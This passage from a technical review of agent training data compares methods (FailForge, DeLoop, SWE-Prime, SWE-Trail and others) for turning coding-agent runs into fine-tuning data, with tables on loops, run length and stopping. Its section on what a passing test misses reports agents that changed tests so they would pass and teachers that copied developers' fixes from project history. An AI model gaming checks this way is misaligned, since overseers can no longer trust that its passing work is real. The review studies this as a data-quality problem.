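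3. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejects the guide if a reader could reconstruct the fix from it.
4. The teacher attempts the task up to five more times with the guide in its prompt.
5. If an attempt passes the tests, the first success joins the training set, without the guide.

This resembles STaR's use of hints, except that the guide should describe a way of working and leave the teacher to find the answer.

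Lv and colleagues compared FailForge with two simpler methods that used the same number of attempts. One gave the teacher five more attempts without help, and the other gave it a short hint about the specific bug. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on each resulting dataset and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Added to the original RFT data | Tasks recovered | 4B student | 9B student |
|---|---|---|---|
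| Nothing | – | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Successes from more attempts | 119 | 63.0% | 66.4% |
| Successes with specific hints | 352 | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Successes with general guides | 218 | 66.2% | 67.2% |

Before any training, the two student models scored 54.0% and 61.2%. Training on runs from previously unsolved tasks improved both, however Lv and colleagues obtained the runs. The number of runs doesn't explain the improvement, because the smaller student's score still rose from 59.6% to 63.8% when they replaced some of the original runs with the same number of FailForge runs.

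It is less certain that general guides are the best way to get such runs. The scores come from one attempt at each task, and for the larger student, FailForge beat plain extra sampling by only four tasks out of 500. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the two methods tied exactly with one attempt per task for both students.

A separate test gives better evidence that the guides are general. Lv and colleagues gave the teacher a guide written for a different failed task in the same repository, and it recovered 59% as many tasks as it did with the right guide. When they swapped hints in the same way, the figure was 21%. Ouyang and colleagues also used hints, based on failed runs and a reference solution, to collect their satellite-data runs, and their teacher's average success rate rose from 23.5% to 69.3%. On two tasks that it had never solved in 100 attempts, its success rate rose to 57% and 52%.

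GPT-5.4 missed about 22% of the guides that human reviewers judged to reveal too much, so some guides may still have given away part of the fix. Without GPT-5.4's check, the smaller student scored 63.6%, about the same as with hints. The teacher's recorded reasoning also sometimes refers to the guide, which the student never sees. Lv and colleagues tried rewriting the reasoning to remove these references, but the score fell to 62.0%, so they left them in.

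They also measured how the smaller student worked. RFT alone raised the share of runs in which it ran a check before editing from 76.2% to 94.0%, and lowered the median number of edits from 16.5 to 10.7. But it didn't help the student choose the right files to edit. In failed runs, the share of edited files that the developers' fix also changed fell from 38% to 33%. With FailForge, that share was 45%, while the share of runs with a check before editing rose only slightly further, to 97.2%. Apparently, RFT on easier tasks had already taught the student to check before editing, and the harder tasks mainly improved its choice of files.

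In FailForge, Lv and colleagues use failures only to help the teacher succeed later. The student trains only on ordinary successful runs, so its gains come from harder examples and don't show that it has learned to repair its own mistakes.

### Does RFT teach recovery?

In principle, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) should teach some recovery from mistakes, because the kept runs show the agent continuing after a visible failure. But it can teach recovery only from mistakes that the teacher makes, notices and repairs before the run ends. If the teacher never notices a serious mistake, the run usually fails and is discarded, so the student never sees it. The training data also contain no repairs for mistakes that the student often makes but the teacher is too good to make.

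The satellite-data experiment suggests that successful runs can teach a student to handle errors that the environment reports immediately. Hidden mistakes are harder to learn from, and the best test of them comes from agents that operate a desktop computer. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six such agents. Typical mistakes included choosing records from the wrong year, or misreading a quantity and then ordering the wrong amount. Half of the mistakes that became visible took at least 17 steps to do so.

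Hu and colleagues restarted the failed runs from points up to 25 steps after the mistake. They presented the earlier steps to the agent as its own work, without warning it that anything was wrong. A language model then read the agent's first few thoughts and judged whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier steps.

To create training data, they had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from such points in other failed runs. At first they told it which step was wrong, then gave more detailed hints if it kept failing. If it never succeeded, a teacher model made one attempt. They kept the first continuation that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the same Qwen model on 8,577 such recoveries. The earlier mistakes stayed in the model's context, but it was trained only on the recovery, much as it would be with loss masking.

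For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks from a clean start. The table gives the results on the original model's failures and on ordinary desktop tasks started from scratch.

| Training runs | Recognised the error | Completed the task after the error | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
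| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

The completion figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Training on ordinary successful runs raised recognition by only 3.7 points, compared with 15.3 for training on the recovery runs. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on successful runs alone to teach an agent to notice hidden mistakes.

The test favoured the recovery runs, because both began partway through a task that had already gone wrong. A student could learn from this format to look for a problem. But that wouldn't easily explain the larger improvement on ordinary tasks, where there was no earlier mistake to find.

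Recognising an error is also much easier than repairing it. Even after recovery training, the agent completed the task in only 1.9% of cases. Across the six agents that Hu and colleagues tested without this training, runs that recognised the mistake succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for runs that didn't. An agent may notice that an order is wrong but not correct it, or correct the order and forget to update the spreadsheet that depends on it.

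The figures may not apply to software agents, whose tests and error messages expose some mistakes quickly. SWE-Lego, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning and FailForge can't show whether they do, because their main results are resolve rates, which count a task as solved whether the agent repaired a mistake or never made one.

The takeover experiment by Lauffer and colleagues comes closest for software, since its teacher continues from situations that the student got into. For the larger student, almost all of the benefit depended on masking the student's own opening steps. Masking mattered much more here than in SWE-Lego, probably because the masked steps came from a weak student and contained more mistakes than a strong teacher's would.

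## Repeating, persisting and stopping

An agent that fails to repair a mistake may keep working for a long time. Suppose it has just put the invalid pattern `\z` into Django's username validator. It could repeatedly open the same 25 lines of the file, learning nothing new. It could run its script, read the error and try a different pattern. Or, once the script passes, it could run the project's own tests before submitting.

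A run gets longer when the agent repeats an action, tries a new approach after a failure, or checks a finished fix, but only some of these extra steps are useful. Repeating an action without getting new information is nearly always a waste. A user would want the agent to try a new approach when one fails, and checking the fix may catch a bad patch.

### What the measures count

Researchers have measured repetition, persistence and stopping in several ways. Pan and colleagues counted loops, turns and empty patches for SWE-Gym. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues counted repeated commands and runs that hit a limit. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured run length and validation in 19 agents. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents to stop repeating themselves and defined a loop more strictly.

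| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loop rate (SWE-Gym) | Runs with the same action three times in a row | Misses an agent that alternates between two useless actions |
| Repetitive sequence (SWE-smith) | The longest series of one command, ignoring its arguments | Counts reading ten different files as repetition |
| Loop rate (DeLoop) | Runs with a call that matches an earlier one in its arguments and its output | Can count a useful repeat of a test |
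| Validation share | Steps spent on tests and reproduction scripts | Mixes checks of a good fix with tests of failed ones |
| Turns per run | Every step | Doesn't separate repeating, retrying and checking |
| Runs ended by a limit | Runs that the agent did not finish | Doesn't show what the agent was doing |

DeLoop's definition of a loop needs care when applied to software. If an agent's second fix fails in the same way as its first, its script may print exactly the same error. The definition counts this as a loop, even though the agent has learned that the second fix doesn't work.

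None of these measures picks out only the cases where an agent tries a new approach after a failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção come closest with a label for any edit to a file the agent has already edited, but that label also covers a single fix made in several steps.

### Loops before and after training

Pan and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before and after training on their 491 successful runs. They stopped each run after 100 turns or when it filled the model's context of about 32,000 tokens.

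| Benchmark and model | Runs with a loop | Turns per run | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 7B | 39.6% → 21.0% | 21.9 → 35.3 | 45.8% → 33.8% |
| Verified, 14B | 32.1% → 21.3% | 25.5 → 30.1 | 44.9% → 14.5% |
| Verified, 32B | 29.4% → 23.8% | 24.6 → 31.6 | 9.5% → 13.8% |
| Lite, 7B | 47.0% → 31.0% | 20.3 → 22.2 | 40.3% → 29.7% |
| Lite, 14B | 31.7% → 27.1% | 23.2 → 21.4 | 49.7% → 18.1% |
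| Lite, 32B | 16.7% → 18.1% | 15.5 → 29.3 | 27.0% → 18.1% |

The loop rate fell in five of the six comparisons. It rose only for the 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Lite, by about four tasks in 300. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's low starting rate. The model's runs also became almost twice as long, which gave it more chances to repeat an action three times.

They suggest that fewer loops let the agent make more edits, since empty patches fell as well. This explanation fits the results for the two smaller models. For the largest model, loops and empty patches moved in opposite directions on both benchmarks, so fewer loops can't fully explain the change in its empty patches.

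The experiment also doesn't show that the success filter reduced looping, because Pan and colleagues did not measure loops in a student trained on unfiltered runs. The teachers may have looped less than the untrained students, in which case imitating the teachers' failed runs might also have reduced looping.

SWE-smith's student still repeated commands much more than its teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student used the same command at least ten times in a row in more than 25% of its runs, compared with fewer than 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But Yang and colleagues counted commands as the same even when their arguments differed, and 73% of the longest series consisted of commands to view a file. Typically, the student paged through a file when it could have searched for the relevant line. This is inefficient, but each page gives the student new information, so the 25% isn't comparable with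 SWE-Gym's loop rates.

The set-up may have encouraged this habit. Yang and colleagues showed the student only the five most recent command outputs, a limit they describe only for the student, not the teacher. By the time the student viewed the tenth part of a file, it could no longer see the first. It may have gone back to parts that had dropped out of its context, but nobody has tested this.

### Are loops a cause of failure or a symptom?

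Yang and colleagues report that a run with a repetitive series of ten has an 89% chance of failing. The student failed about 60% of all tasks, so its runs without such a series must have failed about half the time.

If the repetition caused this difference, breaking it should help a lot. About 125 of the 500 runs had a long series, and about 14 of those succeeded. At the success rate of the other runs, about 62 would have succeeded, almost 50 more.

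Yang and colleagues tried to break the repetition by changing the scaffold:

1. After four file views in a row, or six uses of any other command, the scaffold added a warning to the output. It advised the model to try something else, such as a search.
2. If the series continued to six views or eight uses of another command, the scaffold sampled the next action up to ten times and took the first one that used a different command.
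3. If the series got longer still, the scaffold raised the temperature or inserted text into the model's own messages.

These changes greatly reduced repetition, but the student solved 192 tasks, about nine fewer than before. Variations on the method gave similar results. A drop of nine tasks could easily be due to chance, but the predicted gain of almost 50 clearly did not appear.

Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that the student repeats itself because the task is too hard or too unlike its training data, and that it would have failed even without the repetition. The experiment supports this fairly well. Breaking a series of repeats freed the steps the student would have wasted, but the student did not solve more tasks with them.

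However, the scaffold could make the student change its next action but couldn't help it choose a better one. It also interrupted students that had a good reason to read several files in a row, which may have made some otherwise successful runs fail and hidden a small benefit. A student trained to choose a better next action might still gain from escaping a loop.

### Training agents to break loops

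Chen and colleagues trained agents to do this. Most of their experiments use CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. One task is to count groups of online servers on a grid. The agent should find an unvisited server, mark it as visited, and continue. In one run, Qwen3-8B searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server.

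The matching calls in a loop don't have to be consecutive, and calling a function again and getting a new answer doesn't count.

Shortening the model's history made loops much more common. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history, and in 57.3% when the scaffold replaced older steps with a summary each time the history passed 4,096 tokens. Chen and colleagues also took 300 points from such runs and removed the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

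DeLoop builds its training data from the agent's own loops:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and a program finds each repeated call.
2. The program looks later in the same run for the first action that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the server example, this is the call that marks the server as visited.
3. The two actions form a pair, with the history from just before the repeated call. If the agent never escapes the loop, the program makes no pair.
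4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one.

This requires no test results. Of the 8,000 training pairs, 82.6% came from runs that failed their task, which RFT would have thrown away.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 300 new tasks, with summarised histories.

| Training | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
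|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Imitating solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty for each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with added pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

Imitating solved runs (RFT) reduced loops only modestly, about as much as expected given how many solved runs contain loops. In a separate set of runs, the untrained model solved the task in 15.1% of runs with a loop and 32.3% of runs without one. At a loop rate of 57.3%, about 39% of successful runs would therefore contain a loop, and a student that imitated them perfectly would loop equally often. The actual student looped in 42.7% of its runs. The calculation is rough, because it combines figures from different tasks and assumes that the solved runs came from the same model in the same setting.

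Many runs succeed despite a loop, so RFT can't reduce looping much. Imitating only the actions that broke the loops wasn't much better, with a loop rate of 37.7%. Looping fell much more when training also made the repeated call less likely.

GRPO also reduces looping when the model receives a penalty for every repeated call, which cut the loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0%. When Chen and colleagues instead gave one loop-related reward for the whole run, 47.3% of runs still looped, so the penalty worked better when it applied to individual steps. They did not train GRPO on task success, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary online RL would reduce loops. The GRPO result also comes from one evaluation, while DeLoop's 6.1% is an average of three.

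### What replaced the loops

DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's steps by more than two-thirds, but the model solved almost the same number of tasks as before. To see what it did instead of looping, Chen and colleagues stopped runs at 250 points where the untrained model had looped, and prompted each model for its next action.

The share of repeated calls fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the share of actions that matched the recorded way out of the loop barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.2%. Calls to `Done`, which submits an answer and ends the run, changed the most. They rose from 3.6% to 24.0%, and to 26.0% in the model trained with GRPO's loop penalty. So at these points the model had mostly learned to stop rather than to find a way out of the loop.

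Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but they don't fully explain the drop in the loop rate. Between the sixth and tenth steps, 22.3% of the untrained model's actions were loops, compared with 4.1% after DeLoop. Training also removed some useful repetition. Repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, though loops fell much further, from 24.9% to 2.5%.

The results for the smallest model fit the view that loops are a symptom, as does another test in which the scaffold refused to run repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and solved 25.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't reduce loops either.

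Larger models benefited more. With summarised histories, DeLoop raised the share of tasks solved from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. This is some evidence that a model can fail a task it is able to solve because it gets stuck. But most of the gain only made up for the roughly nine points each model had lost when its history was summarised. With the full history, Qwen3-32B improved from 46.3% to 51.3%, or 15 tasks out of 300. DeLoop also changed how soon the models stopped, so fewer loops may not explain all of these gains.

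On Terminal-Bench, DeLoop reduced useless duplicate calls from 16.6 to 6.9 per task, so the habit it teaches carries over to work in a terminal. Chen and colleagues did not test it on GitHub issues.

### Longer runs and step limits

In SWE-Gym, training made runs longer in five of the six comparisons. For the largest model on SWE-bench Verified, fewer runs contained a loop after training, so more frequent looping can't explain the increase. The loops could have become longer, which wouldn't show up in the results because Pan and colleagues counted a run with 50 repeats the same as a run with three. The agent could also have used the extra turns to try new fixes or check finished ones. The turn count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

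The students' runs were also longer than the runs they had imitated, which averaged about 19 turns. We should expect this in part, because the students fail more often than their training examples did and the filter removes examples of giving up after a visible failure.

The filter also removes runs that end almost at once. Pan and colleagues counted the messages in each run, about two per turn. A quarter of the teachers' failed runs ended within nine messages, while the shortest successful run had 13. Training only on successes therefore gives a student no examples shorter than 13 messages. Some of the increase in turns may come from students that used to stop early and now keep working.

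SWE-smith's student was quite efficient when it succeeded. On tasks that it and Claude both solved, the student averaged 24.8 steps and Claude 25.6. Across all the tasks each model solved, the averages were 24.9 and 29.1. This gap is larger because Claude solved harder tasks. With a very low step limit, the student would have solved more tasks than Claude.

The student also solved tasks late in long runs: 31 of them, about 15% of its total, took 40 steps or more. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that it can stay focused. With a limit of 40 steps instead of 75, it would have lost most or all of those successes.

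More often, though, a long run ended in failure. A limit on steps or cost ended 53% of the student's failed runs, or about 160 of its 500 runs. This rarely happened to Claude. Yang and colleagues sorted the student's failures by how far it had got:

- If it had not edited any source file or run a test, they classed it as stuck at finding the bug.
- If it had run a test or a script but not edited any source file, they classed it as stuck at reproducing the bug.
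- If it had edited the source, they checked whether it had changed every file that the developers' fix changed. If not, they blamed the choice of files, and otherwise the edit itself.

The student often hit a limit before it had changed any source code, so in those runs it wasn't trying one fix after another. A high rate of step-limit failures is therefore poor evidence that RFT teaches useful persistence.

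Runs that hit a limit don't always fail, because some of the unfinished patches that SWE-agent submits pass. Yang and colleagues warn that a single average for the student's steps or cost can mislead, because most of its failed runs continue until the scaffold stops them. A higher limit would therefore make the same student seem more persistent.

### Why failed runs are longer

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones, possibly because an agent that finds a fix can submit it and stop, while one that hasn't found a fix keeps searching. The difference in length therefore doesn't show that working longer causes failure.

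Task difficulty also affects both run length and success. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones, and solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With 100 tasks of each kind, its solved runs average 24 steps and its failed runs average 36. The failed runs are 50% longer on average, even though run length is unrelated to success among the easy tasks or among the hard ones.

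Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents they studied took more steps on harder tasks, meaning those that fewer agents solved. Each agent's failed runs were also longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%.

The SWE-smith student had the largest gap, at 111.9%. If its successful runs averaged 24.9 steps, its failed runs averaged about 53. Most of that gap probably comes from runs that hit a limit. If those runs lasted close to 75 steps, the student's other failures averaged about 28, hardly more than its successes. The cost limit ended some runs sooner, so that average is probably higher than 28. Skywork's agent, also built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a gap of only 18.9%, so not every agent of that size has such a large gap.

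The pattern reverses among runs on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks (63%).

This doesn't show that working longer helps, because the stronger agents may also read and test more. The best test would compare many runs by the same agent on the same task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task. Even that test would have to account for agents being able to stop once they succeed.

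The failed and successful runs of SWE-Gym's teacher had almost the same average length, at 39.2 and 39.9 messages, but the failed runs varied much more. At least a quarter of the failed runs had nine messages or fewer, and at least a tenth had 100 or more. Only about one successful run in ten had more than 65. The filter removed the runs that ended almost immediately and most of the runs that went on to the limit, so the average hardly changed.

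### Knowing when to stop

A good agent should keep working until its patch is correct, then submit it. When the SWE-smith student ended a run itself, its patch was correct 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude. Yang and colleagues conclude that the student is good at judging whether it has solved a task.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they leave out runs that hit a limit. The student solved 40.2% of all tasks and 60% of those where it ended the run itself, so it must have ended about two-thirds of its runs itself. For Claude, the rates were 58.2% and 63% respectively, which means it ended about 92% itself. The student's 60% therefore leaves out about a third of the benchmark, which probably contains many of the hardest tasks, while Claude's 63% covers nearly all of it.

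An agent can also get a high share of its submissions right without good judgement. One that always submitted its first patch unchecked would score the same as the student if 60% of those patches were right. To measure judgement, researchers would have to stop the agent at many points, test its current patch, and see whether it was more likely to submit when the patch was correct.

About 40% of the student's own submissions were wrong, or roughly 130 patches. RFT doesn't directly train the student to spot wrong patches, because every submission it imitates was correct.

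Another model can learn to spot some of them. Pan and colleagues trained a model to choose among attempts, using 1,318 successful runs and 1,318 failed ones. It estimated the probability that each run's patch was correct. In one experiment, using these estimates to choose the best of eight attempts gave a resolve rate of about 27%. When the model was trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude, the rate levelled off at about 22%. It worked best when its training data also included runs by the student model whose attempts it rated.

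A finished run contains some evidence of whether it succeeded, and a model of the same size as the student can learn to use it. This suggests that failed runs, which RFT discards, are useful for learning when to stop, though it doesn't show that the student could make the same judgement while working.

Stopping a run just because the agent seems stuck isn't a good substitute. When Chen and colleagues had the scaffold end runs in which Qwen3-8B seemed stuck, the share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. The drop is about ten tasks in a single evaluation, but it suggests that some of those runs would have recovered.

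An agent could also stop and say that it couldn't solve the task, which would spare the user from having to discover that the patch is wrong. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how often their student models did this. In SWE-agent, the `submit` command is for agents that have finished and for those that can't get any further, so the command alone doesn't show whether an agent gave up. An empty patch doesn't show this either, because the agent may instead have got stuck in a loop or run out of steps.

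The difference might appear in the thought the student writes just before submitting. The SWE-smith student's benchmark runs, which Mehtiyev and Assunção used in their comparison, are public. Someone could read the final thoughts in the roughly 130 runs that ended with a wrong submission and count how often the student wrote that the problem remained.

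## What a passing test does not check

RFT's filter tests only the final patch, so the student may imitate copied answers, lucky guesses, a lot of wasted work, or wrong fixes that pass the tests.

### What the filter lets through

Weak tests can let a wrong fix pass. The Django username issue names two validator classes. If the tests tried only one, a patch that fixed only that class would pass, and the student would train on the run. It's unclear how often this happens in training data. Tao and colleagues checked their successful runs for other faults but give no rate for this one. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that even carefully reviewed tests can be faulty.

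Tao and colleagues removed about 500 of their 14,600 successful runs (3%) as low quality, including runs in which the agent had changed the tests. Their student's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, a gain of only three tasks.

Tao and colleagues removed project history to stop the teacher from copying the developers' fix out of it. In real tasks, they removed everything dated after the issue. In artificial tasks, they removed the whole history, because the correct code is older than the inserted bug. On 100 tasks, the teacher's success rate was 31% with the history and 30% without it, and the average run grew from 61.8 to 62.5 turns.

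A difference of one task in 100 could easily be chance. It also doesn't measure how often the agent read the history, since copying a fix the agent could have found by itself doesn't raise the success rate.

Lucky edits are harder to count than unchecked ones, because a run doesn't show whether the agent understood the bug. In 1,500 ordinary runs that *SWE-Trail* collected from the open model GLM-5.1, about 13% of the runs with an edit had no test or other executable check after the last edit. Most of the 1,500 runs failed, so the share among successful runs may be different. An unchecked edit also isn't necessarily a guess.

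A run can pass its tests and still contain wasted work. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) flagged 13.6% of a random sample of 1,024 successful CoderForge runs for stopping early, making no real edit, repeating a shell command or repeating an error. The edit rule counts only changes made with the file-editing tool, so it may wrongly flag agents that changed the code from the terminal. But the figure may also understate waste, because the sample came from the quarter of successful runs that met a length limit and a few other conditions, and longer runs have more room for waste.

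Two runs solved the same task in Pygments, a library that colours source code. One took 36 steps to read the code, diagnose the problem, plan a fix and review it. The other took 73 steps, many of them spent interrupting stuck commands and killing processes. Both runs pass the test filter and count as equally good training examples.

### Ranking runs that all pass

Li and colleagues tried to separate such runs with a score that a program computes from each run's record, without using the patch or a language model. The score combines seven measures, whose weights they set by hand.

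The largest weight, 0.30, goes to whether command outputs become more repetitive than at the start, a rough sign that the agent has narrowed its search. The next largest, 0.25, goes to whether each thought matches the next action, as when the agent writes that it will run the tests and then does. The other measures reward using varied tools, working on fewer files over time, making the first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through the run, changing tool or file after an error, and avoiding the flagged patterns.

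These measures are crude, since an agent stuck in a loop also gets repetitive outputs, but they do reflect something people recognise as quality. Software-engineering students compared pairs of successful runs on the same task without seeing the scores. On the 724 pairs where presentation order did not affect the verdict, the students agreed with the score 78.7% of the time.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, used a more elaborate procedure on the 32,161 successful runs in Nebius's dataset:

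1. A program gives each run five scores and averages them. A run scores well if the agent inspected the repository before its first edit and ran a check after its last, if its tool calls rarely failed, if it never made the same call twice in a row, if it didn't find the fix in the history, and if its patch was no larger than the developers' own.
2. The program groups similar issues and takes the best runs from each group, until it has 10% of the total.
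3. A language model divides each of these runs into segments with one purpose, such as tracing where a function is used. It scores each segment from 0 to 10 with the developers' fix in view, based on whether the segment helped, whether a student could learn from it and whether it was risky.
4. The student trains only on segments that score at least 7. The others stay in its context with loss masking.

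### Do better-ranked runs train better students?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on several sets of 1,024 successful runs, with the same training settings each time. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They matched the top, bottom and random sets by task source and kept the numbers of tasks and repositories similar. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

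| Training runs | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest runs | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| High scores, with the same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

The top set beat the random set by 2.8 points, or 14 tasks, but Li and colleagues trained only one student on each set. Shen and colleagues evaluated 78 experimental conditions three times each and found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points. With that much variation, the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 2.8-point gap could be due to chance. The 5.8-point gap between the top and bottom sets is much less likely to be due to chance.

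Li and colleagues also report that selection helps most on hard tasks, where the top student solved three of 45 (6.7%) and the random one solved one (2.2%). A difference of two tasks is too small to support that claim.

Another result suggests that the noise is large. When Li and colleagues left the match between thoughts and actions out of the rating of runs, the student trained on the new top-rated set scored 23.0%, less than the student trained on random runs. Either that measure is essential or single student scores in this experiment vary by several points.

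It's also unclear which feature of the top runs helped. They had fewer steps than the random runs (34.2 against 41.0) but slightly more text in total, so they had about 820 tokens per step instead of 660. The student may have learned from fuller reasoning at each step rather than from a better-organised search, but this is conjecture because the token count also includes command outputs.

Zheng and colleagues found larger effects. They trained three models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in several programming languages. In the table, "Selected 10%" means the student trained on every step of the selected runs. "SWE-Prime" also masks low-scoring segments.

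| Student and benchmark | Untrained | All 32,161 runs | Random 10% | Selected 10% | SWE-Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Verified | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 40.4% | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Verified | 44.8% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Pro | 8.2% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 11.2% | 24.6% | 10.8% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
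| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Pro | 29.6% | 31.1% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 34.8% |

The selected tenth did about as well as the full set and beat the random tenth by 4 to 12 points. That gap is probably too large and too consistent to be chance, but its size could be misleading if the random tenth was unusual. Zheng and colleagues drew only one random tenth, and training on it helped surprisingly little. By comparison, Shen and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's score from about 24% to about 40% by training it on 3,000 runs from another teacher.

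Masking the low-scoring segments added another 2 to 8 points, which put SWE-Prime ahead of the full set in all six comparisons. In the experiment on Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, masking steps in successful runs lowered the score, so what gets masked may matter a good deal.

But apart from GLM-4.7-Flash's 10-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Prime's lead over the full set is only 2 to 4 points. Zheng and colleagues do not report repeating the training, and they chose two settings by testing Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified itself. With a segment threshold of 7, it scored 53.2%. Thresholds of 5, 8 and 9 gave 46.8%, 49.6% and 47.0%, all below the 51.0% it scored when trained on every run. The 2.2-point lead for that model therefore partly reflects picking the best of several results. The other five comparisons used the same settings without further tuning, so they are better evidence.

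In a smaller study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 16 selections of 500 to 2,000 runs each, also from Nebius's dataset. Han's quality score is higher for runs in which the agent seldom repeats a similar action after an error, takes few steps for the task, varies its actions and uses what it has read.

Han did not measure resolve rates, arguing that models of this size solve almost no tasks, although other trained 7-billion-parameter students have solved 10% or more. Han mainly measured the student's loss on 200 unseen high-scoring runs, which is how badly it predicted the teacher's words and actions. Training on 1,000 runs instead of 500 cut this loss by about 13%. Choosing the highest-scoring runs instead of random ones changed it by less than 1% at either size.

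With 2,000 training runs each, the student trained on selected runs had a 3.6% lower loss on high-scoring test runs than the student trained on random runs (p = 0.016). The two had almost identical losses (0.394) on randomly chosen test runs, and the student trained on selected runs did worse on low-scoring ones. It had become better at predicting runs like those it had trained on, which doesn't show that it was a better agent. None of the 16 students produced a correctly formatted tool call in Han's tests, so a low loss did not make them usable.

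### What the students do differently

Students trained on higher-ranked runs took fewer steps in the experiments that ran them as agents. Li and colleagues' students averaged 50.7 steps after training on the top set, 57.6 after the random set and 63.5 after the bottom set. SWE-Prime's students took 4 to 13 fewer turns than students trained on all the successful runs.

The students also solved more tasks, so Zheng and colleagues argue that they weren't simply giving up sooner. The students repeated themselves less, more often inspected the repository before editing (by up to 9.6 percentage points), and made fewer failed tool calls. The first stage of SWE-Prime selects runs for those same features, so these changes are good evidence that students copy them, but they don't establish that the features led to the extra solved tasks.

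Other habits did not transfer from the training runs to the student. The runs in Li and colleagues' top set scored 0.83 out of 1 for changing tool or file after an error. The student trained on them scored only 0.19 on its own runs, lower than the student trained on random runs (0.27). It may have encountered different errors from the teacher's, and its training runs may have contained too few errors to learn from.

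*SWE-Trail* changes how the teacher's runs are produced instead of selecting from finished ones. Its "history" is earlier attempts at the same task, not past versions of the repository. On one Rust task, every failed attempt made an edit and then kept reading without running the tests. A program turns such patterns into rules for recognising similar situations in new runs.

When a rule matches, the scaffold samples eight possible next actions from the teacher, which never receives the earlier attempts. The scaffold then tries the default action and one alternative from the same point for two steps each. A language model compares the results, and the teacher continues from the better one.

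The experiment used 300 tasks with five runs each, and the students trained on every run, whether or not it passed. The table compares ordinary runs, runs from the procedure without earlier attempts, and runs from the full procedure. The scores are averages over three trained copies of a 124-billion-parameter student.

| Training runs | Passing runs out of 1,500 | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
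|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 292 | 63.3% | 41.2% |
| Procedure without earlier attempts | 329 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Full procedure | 345 | 65.7% | 42.8% |

All three students trained with the full procedure beat all three trained on ordinary runs on both benchmarks. The full procedure's gain over the version without earlier attempts is less certain, at 2.2 points on Multilingual (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.6) and 0.9 on Pro (−0.8 to 2.5). A 14-billion-parameter student also gained, by 1.7 and 1.6 points respectively, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

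Students trained with the full procedure took 6.25 fewer actions per run on Multilingual and 2.50 fewer on Pro than students trained with the version that left out earlier attempts. They also repeated 1.52 and 0.65 fewer file reads, mostly because their runs were shorter. Repeated reads made up about 19% of actions for both groups on both benchmarks. The students did not clearly become more careful, since the share of edited runs with a check after the last edit fell by 0.9 points on Multilingual and rose by 1.0 on Pro.

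The number of passing runs predicted these results poorly. The procedure without earlier attempts produced 37 more passing runs than ordinary sampling, but its students scored only 0.1 points higher on Multilingual.

### Replacing the tests

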